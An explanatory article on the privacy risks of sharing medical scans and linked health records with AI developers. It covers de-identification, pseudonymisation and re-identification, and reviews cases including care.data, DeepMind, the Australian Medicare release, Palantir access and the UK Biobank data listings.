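# Privacy and re-identification when health scans are shared with AI developers

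## What does an AI developer receive when scans are shared?

In medical scan sharing, hospitals pass X-rays, computed tomography (CT) scans and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans to companies and researchers who use them to train artificial intelligence. During training, a program takes in a scan and produces an answer. A training procedure then compares that answer with a doctor's and adjusts the program's internal numbers to shrink the difference. After many thousands of rounds, the resulting model can flag a blood clot or draft a radiologist's report.

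Hospitals normally remove names and other identifying details from scans before sharing them with an outside developer. Each scan still shows one person's body in detail, and the developer often receives much of that person's medical history with it.

### One chest CT, from archive to developer

Joan Pritchard is an invented patient, born on 12 May 1953. She arrives at hospital on 4 March 2025 short of breath. Her doctors suspect a pulmonary embolism, a clot blocking an artery in the lung, and order a chest CT, which builds a stack of cross-sections from X-rays taken at many angles. The scan shows a clot and her pacemaker. She returns to hospital on 19 June, 107 days later.

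The hospital's archive holds her scan in DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), the standard file format for medical images. A DICOM file contains the image's pixels and a DICOM header, which is a block of text fields about the image and the equipment (Wu, de Araujo and colleagues, *Real-World Imaging Data*, 2026).

Pixels make up nearly all of a scan's data. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2025) trained a model on public chest CTs that typically had 200 to 300 slices, each 480 pixels square. That is 46 to 69 million brightness values per scan. Some pixels may form text, because certain machines and software stamp a name or date onto the image itself (burned-in text).

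The header is small and more obviously sensitive. According to *Artificial intelligence tools in clinical neuroradiology*, it includes the patient's name, date of birth and data about the scanner. A hospital can't delete the whole header, because software needs some of its fields to read the image. CT measures density in Hounsfield units, which software recovers by multiplying each stored pixel value by a "slope" and adding an "intercept", both stored in the header. With a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1,024, a stored value of 1,024 becomes 0, the Hounsfield value of water.

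In *INSPECT*, Huang, Huo and colleagues (2023) published 23,248 chest CTs from 19,402 Stanford patients with suspected pulmonary embolism. They kept each scan's slope and intercept, pixel spacing, slice thickness, scanner manufacturer and a few other fields, but replaced the real patient number and scan date.

Stanford released the images with text from radiology reports and patients' coded health records. In a radiology report, a radiologist describes what the scan shows, commonly in sections for clinical information, technique, findings and impressions. Stanford released only the impressions, with names and dates replaced by neutral keywords. The health records contained timestamped entries for diagnoses, drugs, procedures, laboratory results, visits and deaths. The median patient had 5,080 entries.

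Joan's record, prepared in roughly the Stanford manner, would change like this:

| | Hospital archive | Developer's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Joan Pritchard | removed |
| Patient number | 4471902 | P-08813 |
| Birth | 12 May 1953 | age 71 |
| Scan date | 4 March 2025 | 26 January 2025 |
| Report | "Mrs Pritchard has a clot in the right lung. Pacemaker noted." | "Patient has a clot in the right lung. Pacemaker noted." |
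| Later outcome | back in hospital, 19 June 2025 | back in hospital, 13 May 2025 |

The hospital has moved all of Joan's dates back by 37 days. This removes the true dates but keeps the 107-day gap, which the developer would need to predict who will return to hospital.

CT-RATE, a widely used public dataset from a hospital in Istanbul, contains 25,692 chest CTs from 21,304 patients. According to *RadAgent* (2026), each scan comes with a report, patient details and the scan technique. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) removed a few head scans from the dataset, and *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) used a corrected list that drops 37 non-chest volumes from the validation portion. Such scans are rare, but a head scan can contain a recognisable face, and a hospital that believes it is releasing only chest scans has no reason to check for faces.

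### Why developers want so many scans

The number of scans used to train a model varies widely. In 2021, *Medical imaging deep learning with differential privacy* cited evidence that even algorithms approved for diagnosis had often been trained on fewer than 1,000 cases from a single centre. *Vision Foundation Models in Radiology* (2026), a review of newer general-purpose models, lists one that was trained on 98,588 low-dose chest CTs and another that was trained on 160,000 CT scans. Developers need more scans when the event they are studying is rare. Of the 23,248 Stanford studies, only 857 had a recorded return to hospital within a month, so a collection a tenth of that size would contain fewer than a hundred examples.

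A large set of scans from one hospital isn't enough, because scans of the same disease look different from place to place. Wu and colleagues, some of whom work at the imaging company Segmed, attribute this to differences in scanner hardware, X-ray tube voltage, the timing of contrast dye, and the software that turns raw measurements into pictures. *GreenRFM* (2026) describes a hospital in Anhui, China, where technicians could reconstruct the same chest scan in slices 0.625 mm or 5 mm thick, with a sharp or a smooth filter. A model trained on scans from only one hospital may fail at another, and the only way to find out is to test it on outside scans.

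So a single model can use scans of patients from several institutions. *NV-Reason-CT* trained its model on CT-RATE, on a public cancer collection and on internal scans from the US National Institutes of Health, then tested it on outside collections from Stanford and Duke University. Anyone who accepts the terms can access much of this material. *Project Imaging-X* (2026) counted 96 open lung and chest CT datasets holding 279,285 image volumes. The number of people is smaller, since CT-RATE alone contributes 50,188 volumes and counts different reconstructions of the same scan separately.

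Developers also want the health records linked to scans. In *Efficient Multimodal Clinical Question Answering for Pulmonary Embolism Risk Assessment*, Xue, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well small AI models could diagnose clots and predict later deaths, returns to hospital and pulmonary hypertension in the Stanford patients. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a patient who has the outcome above one who does not; 0.5 is no better than chance. The best model, Google's Gemma4 E4B, scored 0.50 from the CT alone, 0.66 from the health record alone and 0.69 from both. The comparison puts the images at a disadvantage, because these models can't read a three-dimensional scan and were given a flat montage of selected slices instead. But outcomes such as death within a year depend on frailty and other illnesses that a chest CT shows only in part. Developers will therefore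 probably still want linked records as image models improve, and those records contain most of the sensitive detail.

### Three routes of access

In the simplest arrangement, the developer receives a copy of the scans. I-MED, Australia's largest radiology network, gave scans to Annalise.ai this way between 2020 and 2022, when it owned the company jointly with the AI firm Harrison.ai. The *Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED*, from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the national privacy regulator, puts the transfer at just under 30 million studies, with a similar volume of reports. I-MED removed or scrambled identifiers before sending the data. Its contract required Annalise.ai to store the data securely and barred it from making patients identifiable or passing the data on. Public datasets such as CT-RATE are also shared as copies, with far more recipients.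 After a hospital shares a copy, it has no technical means of recalling it and has to rely on the recipient's conduct.

A holder can instead keep the scans and give the developer access to them in a secure data environment, a controlled computer system run by or for the holder. The developer's staff log in, train their model there, and take out only files that pass an inspection. They may still see individual records on screen, but they can't take the collection with them.

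On the third route, only a trained model leaves the hospitals, so the developer need not see any scan. *Protecting Data Privacy in the Age of AI-Enabled Ophthalmology* describes the usual version, federated learning. The training code runs on the data at each hospital and sends back model parameters, which a coordinator combines. Wu and colleagues cite a study that used this method across 20 sites to train a model to predict COVID-19 outcomes from chest X-rays and health records. The scans stay at the hospitals, but information about them can still escape. *Medical Imaging AI Opens a Pandora’s Box of Privacy-Related Risks*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), warns that attackers have inferred or reconstructed training data from shared model updates, and that image-generating models can produce near-copies of real patients' scans.

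### De-identified, pseudonymised, anonymous

People use these words loosely, and a good deal of confusion about scan sharing comes from that.

De-identification means removing or altering names, numbers, dates and other identifying details. The right-hand column of Joan's table is de-identified. The term means only that someone took these steps, so people might still be identifiable from the data.

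Joan's copy is also pseudonymised. A code, P-08813, replaces her identity, and the hospital keeps the list that connects the two. In *Pseudonymisation*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, describes the process as one input with two outputs, the coded data and a separately held key, which together can rebuild the original. A hospital may want the key to add later outcomes or to withdraw a patient who objects.

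Data is anonymous only if nobody relevant can identify a person from it by means reasonably likely to be used. Destroying the key would not guarantee this for Joan. The ICO's *Introduction to anonymisation* gives the example of a health dataset without names or addresses in which approximate treatment dates, places and ages may still identify people. A statistic such as "83 of 412 women in their seventies had a clot" would protect her much better, but nobody can train an image model on it. Whether data is anonymous can also depend on who holds it. The hospital with the key can always name Joan, while a research institute without it perhaps cannot. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft, makes this distinction.

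The meaning of "de-identified" varies by country. Australian law counts information as de-identified only when the person is no longer reasonably identifiable, which is close to what British and European regulators call anonymous. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office discourages using "de-identified" as a synonym for "anonymous" or "pseudonymised". In a press release, "de-identified" may therefore mean that the scans meet a strict legal standard or only that someone deleted the names.

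Re-identification means attaching Joan's name to record P-08813. Linkage is a weaker step that establishes that P-08813 and, say, an unnamed X-ray in another collection belong to the same person. *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature* describes software that can be used for both. It compares chest X-rays and finds those from the same patient. To name the patient, an attacker must already have an image of a known person, perhaps from a stolen disc. Without one, the attacker can still match an unknown patient across datasets and combine the details attached to each image. If any of those files is later linked to a name, all of them are identified.

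Guessing Joan's sex or approximate age from her scan does not identify her. Researchers quoted in The Week's *Can AI identify you from medical images?* (2026) stress this distinction, because millions of people share such broad traits and naming one of them usually takes many more details.

### Which harms need a name

Most people think of the harm as a stranger learning a patient's diagnosis. This usually requires re-identification, because a stranger who reads that P-08813 has a clot in the lung learns nothing about Joan without connecting that code to her. Re-identification isn't needed if the cleaning process failed to remove the patient's name. Annalise.ai found and reported a very small number of cases in which I-MED had sent it personal information by mistake.

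An insurer or employer who wants to treat Joan differently must also find her in the data, but may already know more about her than a stranger does. An insurer that has paid for some of her care could know her age, that she has a pacemaker, and that she had two hospital visits 107 days apart. If only one record matches, the insurer has identified her and can see everything else in that record. An insurer could also do harm without re-identifying anyone, by using a model trained on scans from thousands of patients like Joan to set a price for someone whose scan was never in the collection. Removing identifiers from Joan's file does not protect that person.

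Scans can be used for a purpose patients never heard about even if no one is ever identified. I-MED did not tell its patients about the transfer or ask their permission. The Australian commissioner closed the inquiry in July 2025 without action, satisfied that the data no longer counted as personal information. The commissioner held up the project as an example of good privacy practice but declined to endorse I-MED's conduct more widely. *An imaging company gave its patients’ X-rays and CT scans* (Carter and Prictor, 2024) mentions reports of angry patients avoiding I-MED. Those reports are weak evidence of how many stayed away, but a patient who skips a scan out of distrust can be harmed even if every identifier was properly removed. I-MED now describes its data projects to patients on a page called *How We Use Technology to Improve Patient Care*.

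Research practice routinely allows such reuse. Stanford took the chest X-rays in CheXpert, a public set of de-identified images, between 2002 and 2017. Its review board waived individual consent for them, as *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) notes. *Anatomy-Decomposed Chest Computed Tomography (CT) Projections as Scalable Supervision for Bone Suppression* (2026) used the images in work on software that removes bones from X-ray pictures, and states that this required no further consent or ethics approval. The patients had no chance to object to that use, though few probably would have.

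A recipient can also resell coded records without knowing whose they are, as the offer for sale of data from UK Biobank, a British health research resource, showed in April 2026. But resale makes re-identification more likely. The original recipient had signed a contract and may have had nothing to match the records against, whereas a buyer has no contract with the hospital and may own a list of names, ages and hospital visits that could identify Joan.

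## What went wrong when public health bodies shared patient data?

Between 2013 and 2026, at least six public programmes for sharing health data had serious problems, five in England and one in Australia. The Australian programme was the only one in which outsiders identified people by name from a de-identified file. The problems in England were mostly about what health bodies had told patients or failed to tell them.

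### care.data, 2013 to 2016

Most people in England register with a general practitioner (GP), whose practice keeps a record of their health. In spring 2013 the National Health Service (NHS) announced care.data, a programme to copy data from GP practices into a central database. The Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC), which then managed national health data, would supply the data without names to researchers, planners and companies.

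Households received a leaflet that described only the benefits and did not include an opt-out form. Patients could object in two ways, as The Conversation's *Care.data has been scrapped but your health data could still be shared* explains. A type 1 objection stopped the GP practice from sending a patient's data to the HSCIC, and a type 2 objection stopped the HSCIC from passing that data on.

GPs complained that the leaflet was unclear, stories emerged about earlier NHS data deals, and the launch was repeatedly delayed. About 700,000 people had made type 2 objections, but the HSCIC acted on none of them until April 2016. Digital Health News' *Patient opt-outs actioned by January* (2015) reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) found a breach of the first principle of the Data Protection Act, which required fair and lawful processing. The HSCIC then signed a formal undertaking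 to comply with the Act, according to the ICO's *Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC)* (2016).

Digital Health News' *Opt outs have been honoured* (2016) reported that, to repair the problem, the HSCIC, now renamed NHS Digital, had gone through 2.6 billion records by October 2016 and removed 61.7 million. That is 2.4% of the records, which suggests that the count of 700,000 objectors was too low. Official statistics for May 2016, included in medConfidential's timeline *Opt out rates over time* (2026), put the number at 1,228,832, or 2.2% of patients. medConfidential campaigns for the confidentiality of NHS records.

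The government abandoned care.data in July 2016 without having uploaded any GP data. By then Atos, one of eight suppliers, was due £11.4 million, up from £8 million originally. When the Commissioner closed the matter in February 2017, NHS Digital said it had met "both the spirit and the letter" of the undertaking, according to Digital Health News' *NHS Digital will not face "regulatory action" from ICO* (2017). That claim proved premature in July 2018, when NHS Digital disclosed that a coding error in a widely used GP records system had kept about 150,000 more type 2 objections from reaching it.

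The lasting change was the national data opt-out, which replaced type 2 objections in May 2018 and which patients could now register online. Type 1 objections were unchanged and still had a separate form, so England still had two opt-outs that did different things.

### The Royal Free and DeepMind, 2015 to 2024

The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google. The trust wanted to test Streams, an app DeepMind was building to alert doctors to acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Streams applied a standard NHS formula to blood results and used no AI.

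In July 2017, the ICO found that patients had not been adequately informed that the test would use their data (*Royal Free*). The trust had argued that patients implicitly agree to record sharing that supports their own care. The Commissioner rejected this argument for the testing phase, when the app was not yet being used to treat anyone.

The trust accepted the finding and signed an undertaking, and the Commissioner imposed no fine. DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and its rules on patient data.

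A former patient, Andrew Prismall, later sued Google and DeepMind for misuse of private information on behalf of everyone whose records the trust had transferred. The High Court dismissed *Prismall v Google* in May 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024. Claimants in a representative claim must have the same interest, so the judges looked at the least that any one of them could prove. A patient whose records showed only a brief, unremarkable visit might have no viable claim. Neither court ruled that the transfer had been lawful, but the outcome makes it hard for a large group of patients to win damages together, even after a regulator has found against the hospital.

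### Australia's claims release, 2016

In August 2016 the Australian Department of Health published the billing histories of about 2.9 million people, a tenth of the population, on a website where anyone could download them. The file covered services paid for by Medicare, the national health insurer, from 1984, and subsidised medicines from 2003.

The department had encrypted the identity numbers of patients and doctors, moved dates by up to two weeks and removed rare events. It presented the result as de-identified and safe for open release, and did not ask patients for permission.

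Chris Culnane, Benjamin Rubinstein and Vanessa Teague, computer scientists at the University of Melbourne, soon worked out how the department had scrambled the doctors' numbers and reversed the process. They told the department, which took the file down in September 2016 and stressed that nobody had identified a patient.

The following year they did identify patients, without breaking any encryption. *Health Data in an Open World* (2017) describes how they took public facts about well-known people, such as a year of birth and the rough dates of operations or childbirth, and searched the file for matching records. They found unique matches for seven prominent Australians, including three current or former members of parliament and a footballer.

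Rough arithmetic shows why so few facts are enough. A file of 2.9 million people holds perhaps 18,000 women born in a given year. Suppose one in twenty of them had a baby in a particular year. Blurring the date by two weeks either way leaves a four-week window containing about 70 of those births. If one in fifty of these women also had a second child in another known four-week window, only one or two records remain. A unique match could still be the wrong person, because nine tenths of Australians were not in the file, but every further detail that fits makes this less likely. Someone could identify Joan Pritchard's record in the same way from her hospital visits, which were 107 days apart.

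The Australian privacy commissioner concluded in 2018 that the department had breached the Privacy Act in its handling of the doctors' numbers, and accepted an enforceable undertaking from it. The government also introduced a bill to make re-identifying its published data a crime. Parliament never passed the bill, which could not have removed the copies people had already downloaded.

### The GP data collection of 2021

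In May 2021 NHS Digital tried again to build a national database of GP records, this time called General Practice Data for Planning and Research. It would hold pseudonymised, coded records of patients in England. Collection was due to start on 1 July, and patients who objected had until 23 June to opt out.

NHS Digital put this on its website and left GP practices to inform their patients, for example by updating a privacy notice. Campaigners and doctors' groups did the rest of the publicity, much of it advice to opt out. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024) calculated from official counts in *NHS national data opt-outs* that national data opt-outs rose by 1,339,862 in June 2021, from 2.77% to 4.97% of registered patients.

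Many of these people seem to have picked the wrong opt-out. They needed a type 1 objection to keep their records at the GP practice, but according to medConfidential, NHS Digital had clearly signposted only the national opt-out. Type 1 objections rose by only about a quarter, to 3.3% of patients.

The government postponed the start to September and then dropped the date. In July a health minister wrote to GP practices with four conditions for going ahead. The NHS would have to be able to delete the data of people who later opted out, clear its backlog of opt-outs, build a secure data environment and run a public information campaign. The minister also promised that GP data would never leave that environment without the patient's consent.

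The collection failed before it had collected anything. No records had moved, so there had been no leak and no re-identification.

### Foresight, paused in 2025

In 2020, the NHS began collecting GP records for use in the pandemic only. Researchers later used this data to train a national version of Foresight, an AI model that treats a patient's history as a sequence of events and predicts what comes next. The hospital version described in *Foresight* (2022) could in theory forecast one event after another until the patient's death. Researchers trained the national version on de-identified records of 57 million people, inside NHS England's secure data environment.

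The public learned of the national version from a press release in May 2025, although medConfidential dates the start of the project to 2023. The group says the justification was that the model would compare patients before and after COVID-19. The pandemic dataset excluded only patients with type 1 objections, so it would still have included someone who had registered only the national opt-out in 2021, believing it protected their GP record.

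GP leaders said nobody had told them about this use of the records, and NHS England paused the project in June 2025. NHS England maintained that patient privacy was central to the work. There is no sign that anyone re-identified a patient or took records out of the environment. The dispute is about whether training a general forecasting model counts as pandemic research.

The researchers had not asked for any output checks before the pause, so their 2026 preprint contains no findings from the national data, according to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026). The group asks what the 2025 press release, which came with praise from two cabinet ministers, was based on. That question is fair, but medConfidential is a determined opponent of the project, and its claim that the team broke the rules is hard to assess while the investigation report seems to be unpublished.

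### Palantir's access to identifiable data, 2026

The NHS Federated Data Platform connects records held in separate NHS systems to help staff with tasks such as scheduling operations. A consortium led by the US data company Palantir won the £330 million contract for it in November 2023. One part of the platform, the National Data Integration Tenant, takes in identifiable data, such as cancer waiting times, and removes identities before passing the data on.

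In January 2026, NHS England published a data protection impact assessment for this part of its patient data platform, setting out who can see the data and what the risks are. It stated that only NHS England staff could see identifiable records. In May, the *Financial Times* reported on internal documents about an administrator role for outside contractors (summarised in Horton, 2026, *NHS England expands external access to patient data platform amid transparency concerns*). The National Data Guardian, who independently advises on the use of health data in England, had reviewed the assessment beforehand. On 3 June she responded, "We were not aware of this."

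NHS England admitted the error and apologised later that month, but the press did not cover the admission widely until the end of July. Three Palantir engineers had administrator access, and by 15 June another 33 engineers from various suppliers had more limited access, according to NHS England's *Response to the National Data Guardian’s request for clarification*. The engineers could see identifiable data when a technical task required it, but did not do so routinely. Each had security clearance, and NHS England audited their activity every month.

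The health minister Preet Kaur Gill apologised to MPs on 16 June but described the problem as one of wording: "It didn't change who has access to the data" (Digital Health News, *Health minister apologises for NHSE error on FDP data access*, 2026). Palantir's Louis Mosley objected to press reports of "unlimited" access, saying the term referred to a permission inside one staging area.

The minister was right that the controls had stayed the same. But an assessment is meant to let outsiders judge the controls, and the one that the National Data Guardian and the Information Commissioner's Office had reviewed was inaccurate. The National Data Guardian (2026) added in her update of 28 July that she could not verify whether the engineers' access was necessary. *NHS England admits it hid Palantir’s access to patient data* (Stan, 2026) has a headline that goes further than the evidence, since nothing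 published so far shows that NHS England misled anyone on purpose.

NHS England has rewritten its privacy notice and is reviewing who needs access. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Palantir NHS data platform* that 44,000 people had filed legal objections to the platform by late September. Two parliamentary committees have recommended against extending the contract beyond March 2027. Powell (2026) wrote in *What’s happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* that the government had until December 2026 to decide.

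### Kinds of failure

Most of the cases combine more than one kind of failure:

| Case | Communication | Legal basis | Weak de-identification | Undisclosed access or use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| care.data | yes | yes, ignored objections | | |
| Royal Free | yes | yes | | yes |
| Australian claims | | yes, doctors' numbers | yes | |
| GP collection, 2021 | yes | | | |
| Foresight | yes | disputed | | yes |
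| Palantir access | yes | | | yes |

Better de-identification would have prevented only the Australian failure. The Royal Free and Palantir cases involved data that was identifiable by design, and the 2021 collection ended before it gathered any data. A hospital that spends its whole privacy budget on de-identification is guarding against the rarest problem in this table, though also the hardest to undo.

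None of the six disputes was about scans. The Australian file could show that a person had had a CT scan, because Medicare pays for them, but it contained no images. These cases are good evidence of how institutions fail and how the public reacts, but they don't help much in judging how easily someone could recognise a patient from a scan.

### Did the failures cause the opt-outs?

It is tempting to line up scandals with opt-outs and assume that each scandal produced its own. England publishes enough figures to check this for the national opt-out and the type 2 objection it replaced:

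| Date | People opted out | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 1,228,832 | 2.2% |
| July 2018 | 1,602,910 | not given |
| End of May 2021 | 1,683,420 | 2.77% |
| End of June 2021 | 3,023,282 | 4.97% |
| November 2021 | not given | 5.39% |
| January 2024 | not given | 5.40% |
| March 2025 | 3.464 million | 5.6% |
| 23 June 2026 | not given | 5.7% |

The 2021 figures are strong evidence, for data of this kind, that the GP data plan led people to opt out. The number of opt-outs had risen by roughly 80,000 in almost three years, then rose by 1.34 million in a month and levelled off by November. The opt-out rate more than doubled among patients in their forties, from 2.89% to 6.04%, but barely changed among those over 90. Tazare and colleagues compared this with the age pattern in 2017 and concluded that the extra opt-outs among younger adults were directly related to the plan.

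The figures can't show whether people opted out because of the plan itself or because of the way NHS Digital announced it. The pandemic collection of 2020 offers a rough comparison. It also took GP records into a national dataset, and medConfidential notes that national opt-outs fell slightly between March 2019 and June 2020. So people don't seem to opt out simply because the NHS centralises their records. However, the emergency may have made them more tolerant, and few of them may have known about the collection.

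Opt-outs before and after care.data can't be compared, because the government introduced the two objections along with the programme. Some of the early opt-outs may not have been patients' own decisions. Tazare and colleagues cite *The challenge of opt-outs from NHS data* (Piel, Parkes and colleagues, 2018) for signs that a small number of practices had opted patients out by default. medConfidential disputes this. It points out that the NHS wrote to everyone with a type 2 objection in 2018, and the total kept rising instead of falling as surprised patients opted back in. This is some evidence against large-scale default opt-outs, but many people don't answer official letters.

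Mistrust of Palantir seems to have increased national opt-outs, but only slightly. They rose by about 20,000 when the government announced the platform in 2023, and by about 60,000 in the four months before a letter from the health minister, James Frith, dated 21 August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*). Frith blamed media interest. The second rise was 0.1% of the population, whereas the 2021 surge was 22 times as large and took one month. Frith also wrote that the opt-out rate was below 1% before the 2021 surge, which can't be right because it was already 2.77% in May 2021.

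Understanding Patient Data, a UK group that studies public attitudes to health data, found in its review *A State of the Nation* (2026) that opt-outs were broadly stable through 2025, the year Foresight was paused. It found spikes in May and June 2026, when the press ran 143 stories about Palantir and the platform. Stories about Digital ID and cyberattacks appeared in the same months, so the Palantir coverage may not explain all of the increase.

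Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* also covers a survey of 1,279 adults in May 2026. Of those who remembered stories about Palantir, 41% said the coverage made them more likely to opt out or stay opted out, and 29% said it did not. For the UK Biobank sale offer, the figures were 29% and 32%. These are statements of intent, and people's accounts of their own opt-outs are unreliable. In the same survey, 27% thought they had already opted out, when the national rate was 5.62%. The survey covered the whole UK and there are other ways to restrict the use of one's data, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but those differences can hardly explain such a large gap. NHS England itself calls the system complex and potentially confusing in *Cohort 3 the opt out landscape and patient choice*, a report on a public consultation.

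The size of each reaction had little to do with the harm done. The largest, in 2021, was to a plan under which no records had yet been moved. I think it was the largest because people had a deadline, a campaign telling them what to do and a quick way to do it online, while in the other cases at least one of these was missing.

Opting out over Palantir also did not change what the engineers could see. NHS England treats the platform as supporting direct care, which the national opt-out does not cover.

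### What happened to trust, and to research

Confidence in the security of health data fell from 58% in July 2025 to 52% in May 2026, according to Understanding Patient Data. The drop is statistically significant, but several controversies and cyberattacks happened between the two dates, so it cannot be attributed to any single event. An NHS England survey in 2024 found that 83% trusted the NHS to keep data secure. That survey had no "unsure" option, which 27% chose in the later survey, so the difference between the two results does not show that trust collapsed.

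Support for using the data has held up better. In May 2026, 89% were comfortable with the use of their own health data, though 49% said it depended on the situation. AI developers have less public support. Only 35% supported NHS partnerships with technology companies, compared with 46% for universities.

People disagree about how much the opt-outs have harmed research, and nobody has measured it. Tazare and colleagues modelled a hypothetical study of a rare cancer among 10 million adults, designed to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in cases. If 5% of people opt out at random, the chance falls to 78%, and if 20% do, it falls to 71%, so losing participants at the current rate has a modest effect. An opt-out rate of 5.7% would remove about 49 of the 857 studies in the Stanford chest CT collection that were followed by a return to hospital within a month.

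Bias is the more awkward problem, because people don't opt out at random. In June 2026 the opt-out rate was 6.4% among women and 5.0% among men, and in 2021 it ranged from 2.31% in Doncaster to 11.35% in Oldham. If people with anxiety and people with a rare cancer are both unusually likely to opt out, researchers who study only the remaining patients could find a link between the two conditions where none exists. They could not correct for this, because they would need data from the people who opted out.

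medConfidential answers that this harm is always hypothetical. Opt-out rates hardly vary with deprivation, it says, and the cancer registry survived an opt-out that its managers had said would destroy it. Tazare and colleagues likewise found no clear pattern by deprivation, and they cite studies showing that a large GP research database was still broadly representative in May 2021. That was just before the opt-out rate nearly doubled, and representative by age, sex and ethnicity does not mean representative by illness. For now the cancelled and paused programmes are the better-documented loss: England went without the national GP research database that it had planned in 2013 and again in 2021, and Foresight's national model has yet to produce a published result.

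## How did UK Biobank data come to be offered for sale?

UK Biobank is a charity that keeps health data on about 500,000 volunteers for research. The Medical Research Council and the National Institute for Health and Care Research, both public bodies, fund it alongside the charities Wellcome, Cancer Research UK and the British Heart Foundation. The volunteers joined between 2006 and 2010, gave samples and answered questions about their lives. They agreed that approved researchers anywhere in the world, including at companies, could use their data and linked health records for health research in the public interest. None of the six programmes in the previous section asked patients to agree in this way.

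In April 2026, sellers on a Chinese website offered some of UK Biobank's tabular data, such as coded diagnoses, but no scans. UK Biobank also supplies scans, though, and researchers who analyse them had objected to its main safeguard and won exemptions.

Most of the public evidence comes from an internal review by an Oversight Committee that UK Biobank's board set up. UK Biobank (2026) published the committee's report in June.

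### Three listings on Xianyu

On 14 April an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Over the next three days, staff went through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download. Three seemed to offer participant-level data, in which each row describes one volunteer.

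The listing in the email described records on all 500,000 volunteers. UK Biobank staff posed as a buyer, got screenshots from the seller and traced them to an approved project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The lead researcher confirmed that a postgraduate not registered on the project had logged in with a colleague's credentials, exported data and put it up for sale.

Another listing gave too little detail to trace its source, so UK Biobank had a contractor obtain an extract. The extract was traced to a project at Tongji Hospital, where a temporary employee had gained access through a registered researcher's account.

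The remaining listing offered code for extracting protein measurements and showed a screenshot of a table. The coded identifiers in the screenshot could be traced to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, to which UK Biobank had issued them. But when the lead researcher there contacted the seller and reviewed the dataset on offer, it was not the one the project had received. UK Biobank found that it had supplied that dataset to a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. It is still unclear how identifiers from the Beijing project came to appear in a listing for the Shanghai data. UK Biobank banned Beijing Chao-Yang and its partner hospital while it investigated.

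The committee warned that its account relies heavily on what the hospitals said, and that it doesn't know who the sellers were working for or what they wanted. It believes that nobody bought data through these listings, which Alibaba removed. But UK Biobank's contractor obtained real participant-level data, and the Beijing researcher got far enough with another seller to examine a dataset, so other people could have done the same before 14 April.

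On 25 April a second anonymous researcher reported MUMDATA, a Chinese company that offers training in medical data analysis. UK Biobank traced a screenshot in the company's teaching materials to a project at Soochow University, but could not conclusively link a sample dataset the researcher supplied to any project.

UK Biobank was already paying a contractor to watch the internet and the dark web for its data. According to an independent risk expert appointed by the committee, none of UK Biobank's controls detected the listings, and it might never have known about them without the email.

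UK Biobank notified the ICO on 17 April and the government on 20 April, but its full board heard only on 21 April. Volunteers could first read about the incident on 23 April, when a minister told the House of Commons. UK Biobank then emailed about 313,000 people over four days, partly because it feared that spam filters would block a single mass mailing. It posted the last of 112,000 letters on 7 May. The committee found that this timing caused more dissatisfaction than anything else.

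### Why the data could leave

When UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012, it let them download de-identified data to their own computers. Their institutions signed a contract, the Material Transfer Agreement, promising to keep the data secure, not to pass it on, and to delete it when the project ended, usually after three years.

In 2021 UK Biobank opened its Research Analysis Platform, a cloud system where all approved researchers can analyse data without taking a copy. UK Biobank built it mainly because whole genome sequences were too large to send out. Researchers could never download the sequences, but they could download most other data for another three years.

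UK Biobank ended most downloads in August 2024 by marking the files it supplied as non-downloadable. Researchers still needed to export their own results, such as tables and charts for journals, and nobody inspected these files first. A user could therefore open a protected table, change it, save it as a new file and export it as "results". The committee believes that the people behind all three listings modified participant-level data and exported it in this way. The rules forbade this, and every user had completed training on them. The company that ran the platform watched for unusual downloads but could flag them only afterwards.

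UK Biobank knew about the gap. Its risk register already listed the loss or publication of data as its highest strategic risk. In 2025 it had agreed with NHS England and the government that GP records would not go onto the platform until it had an airlock, a check on outgoing files. It did not apply this condition to the diagnoses researchers were already using.

UK Biobank wanted an automated system because of the cost of checking files by hand, which it estimated would take more than 80 full-time staff. In April its chief executive, Rory Collins, expected the system to be ready around the end of 2026, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*. The summary of the committee's report gives early 2027, while an annex gives between April and June.

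An output check should make bulk export much harder, though the committee expects it to make a repeat of the incident impossible. The check would not by itself stop an unregistered colleague from logging in and reading records on screen.

### The imaging exemptions

Imaging researchers outside the UK objected to working only on the platform, because it lacked tools for analysing images. UK Biobank responded by setting up a process for exemptions that let an institution hold its own copy of the data. About 200 institutions have an exemption, typically until the end of 2026. The committee does not break this figure down by type of research, so some exemptions may be for other work that needs heavy computing.

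The objection has some force. Louise Thomas, a professor of metabolic imaging at the University of Westminster, defended the exemptions in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, and declared her own interest in them. She said that people who invent new ways to measure organs have to work with the images directly, and that their models can take months to develop and run even on specialised processors. She warned that "this work will stop" without the exemption.

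UK Biobank has since supplied some of the missing software. Its announcement, *Our latest data release, 2025 Scientific Conference, and new virtual user group*, said that users could launch MONAI, an open-source toolkit for AI-assisted image analysis, directly on the platform. This does not shorten the months of computing that Thomas describes.

None of the listings has been traced to an exemption, so imaging researchers can't be blamed for this incident. But the platform's output checks can't inspect copies held elsewhere. UK Biobank removes facial features from brain MRI scans by default before releasing them, then relies mostly on the contract to protect them. This is a problem for anyone planning to share scans with AI developers, because those who train large image models are the users most likely to say they can't work inside someone else's system.

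### How many copies are still out there

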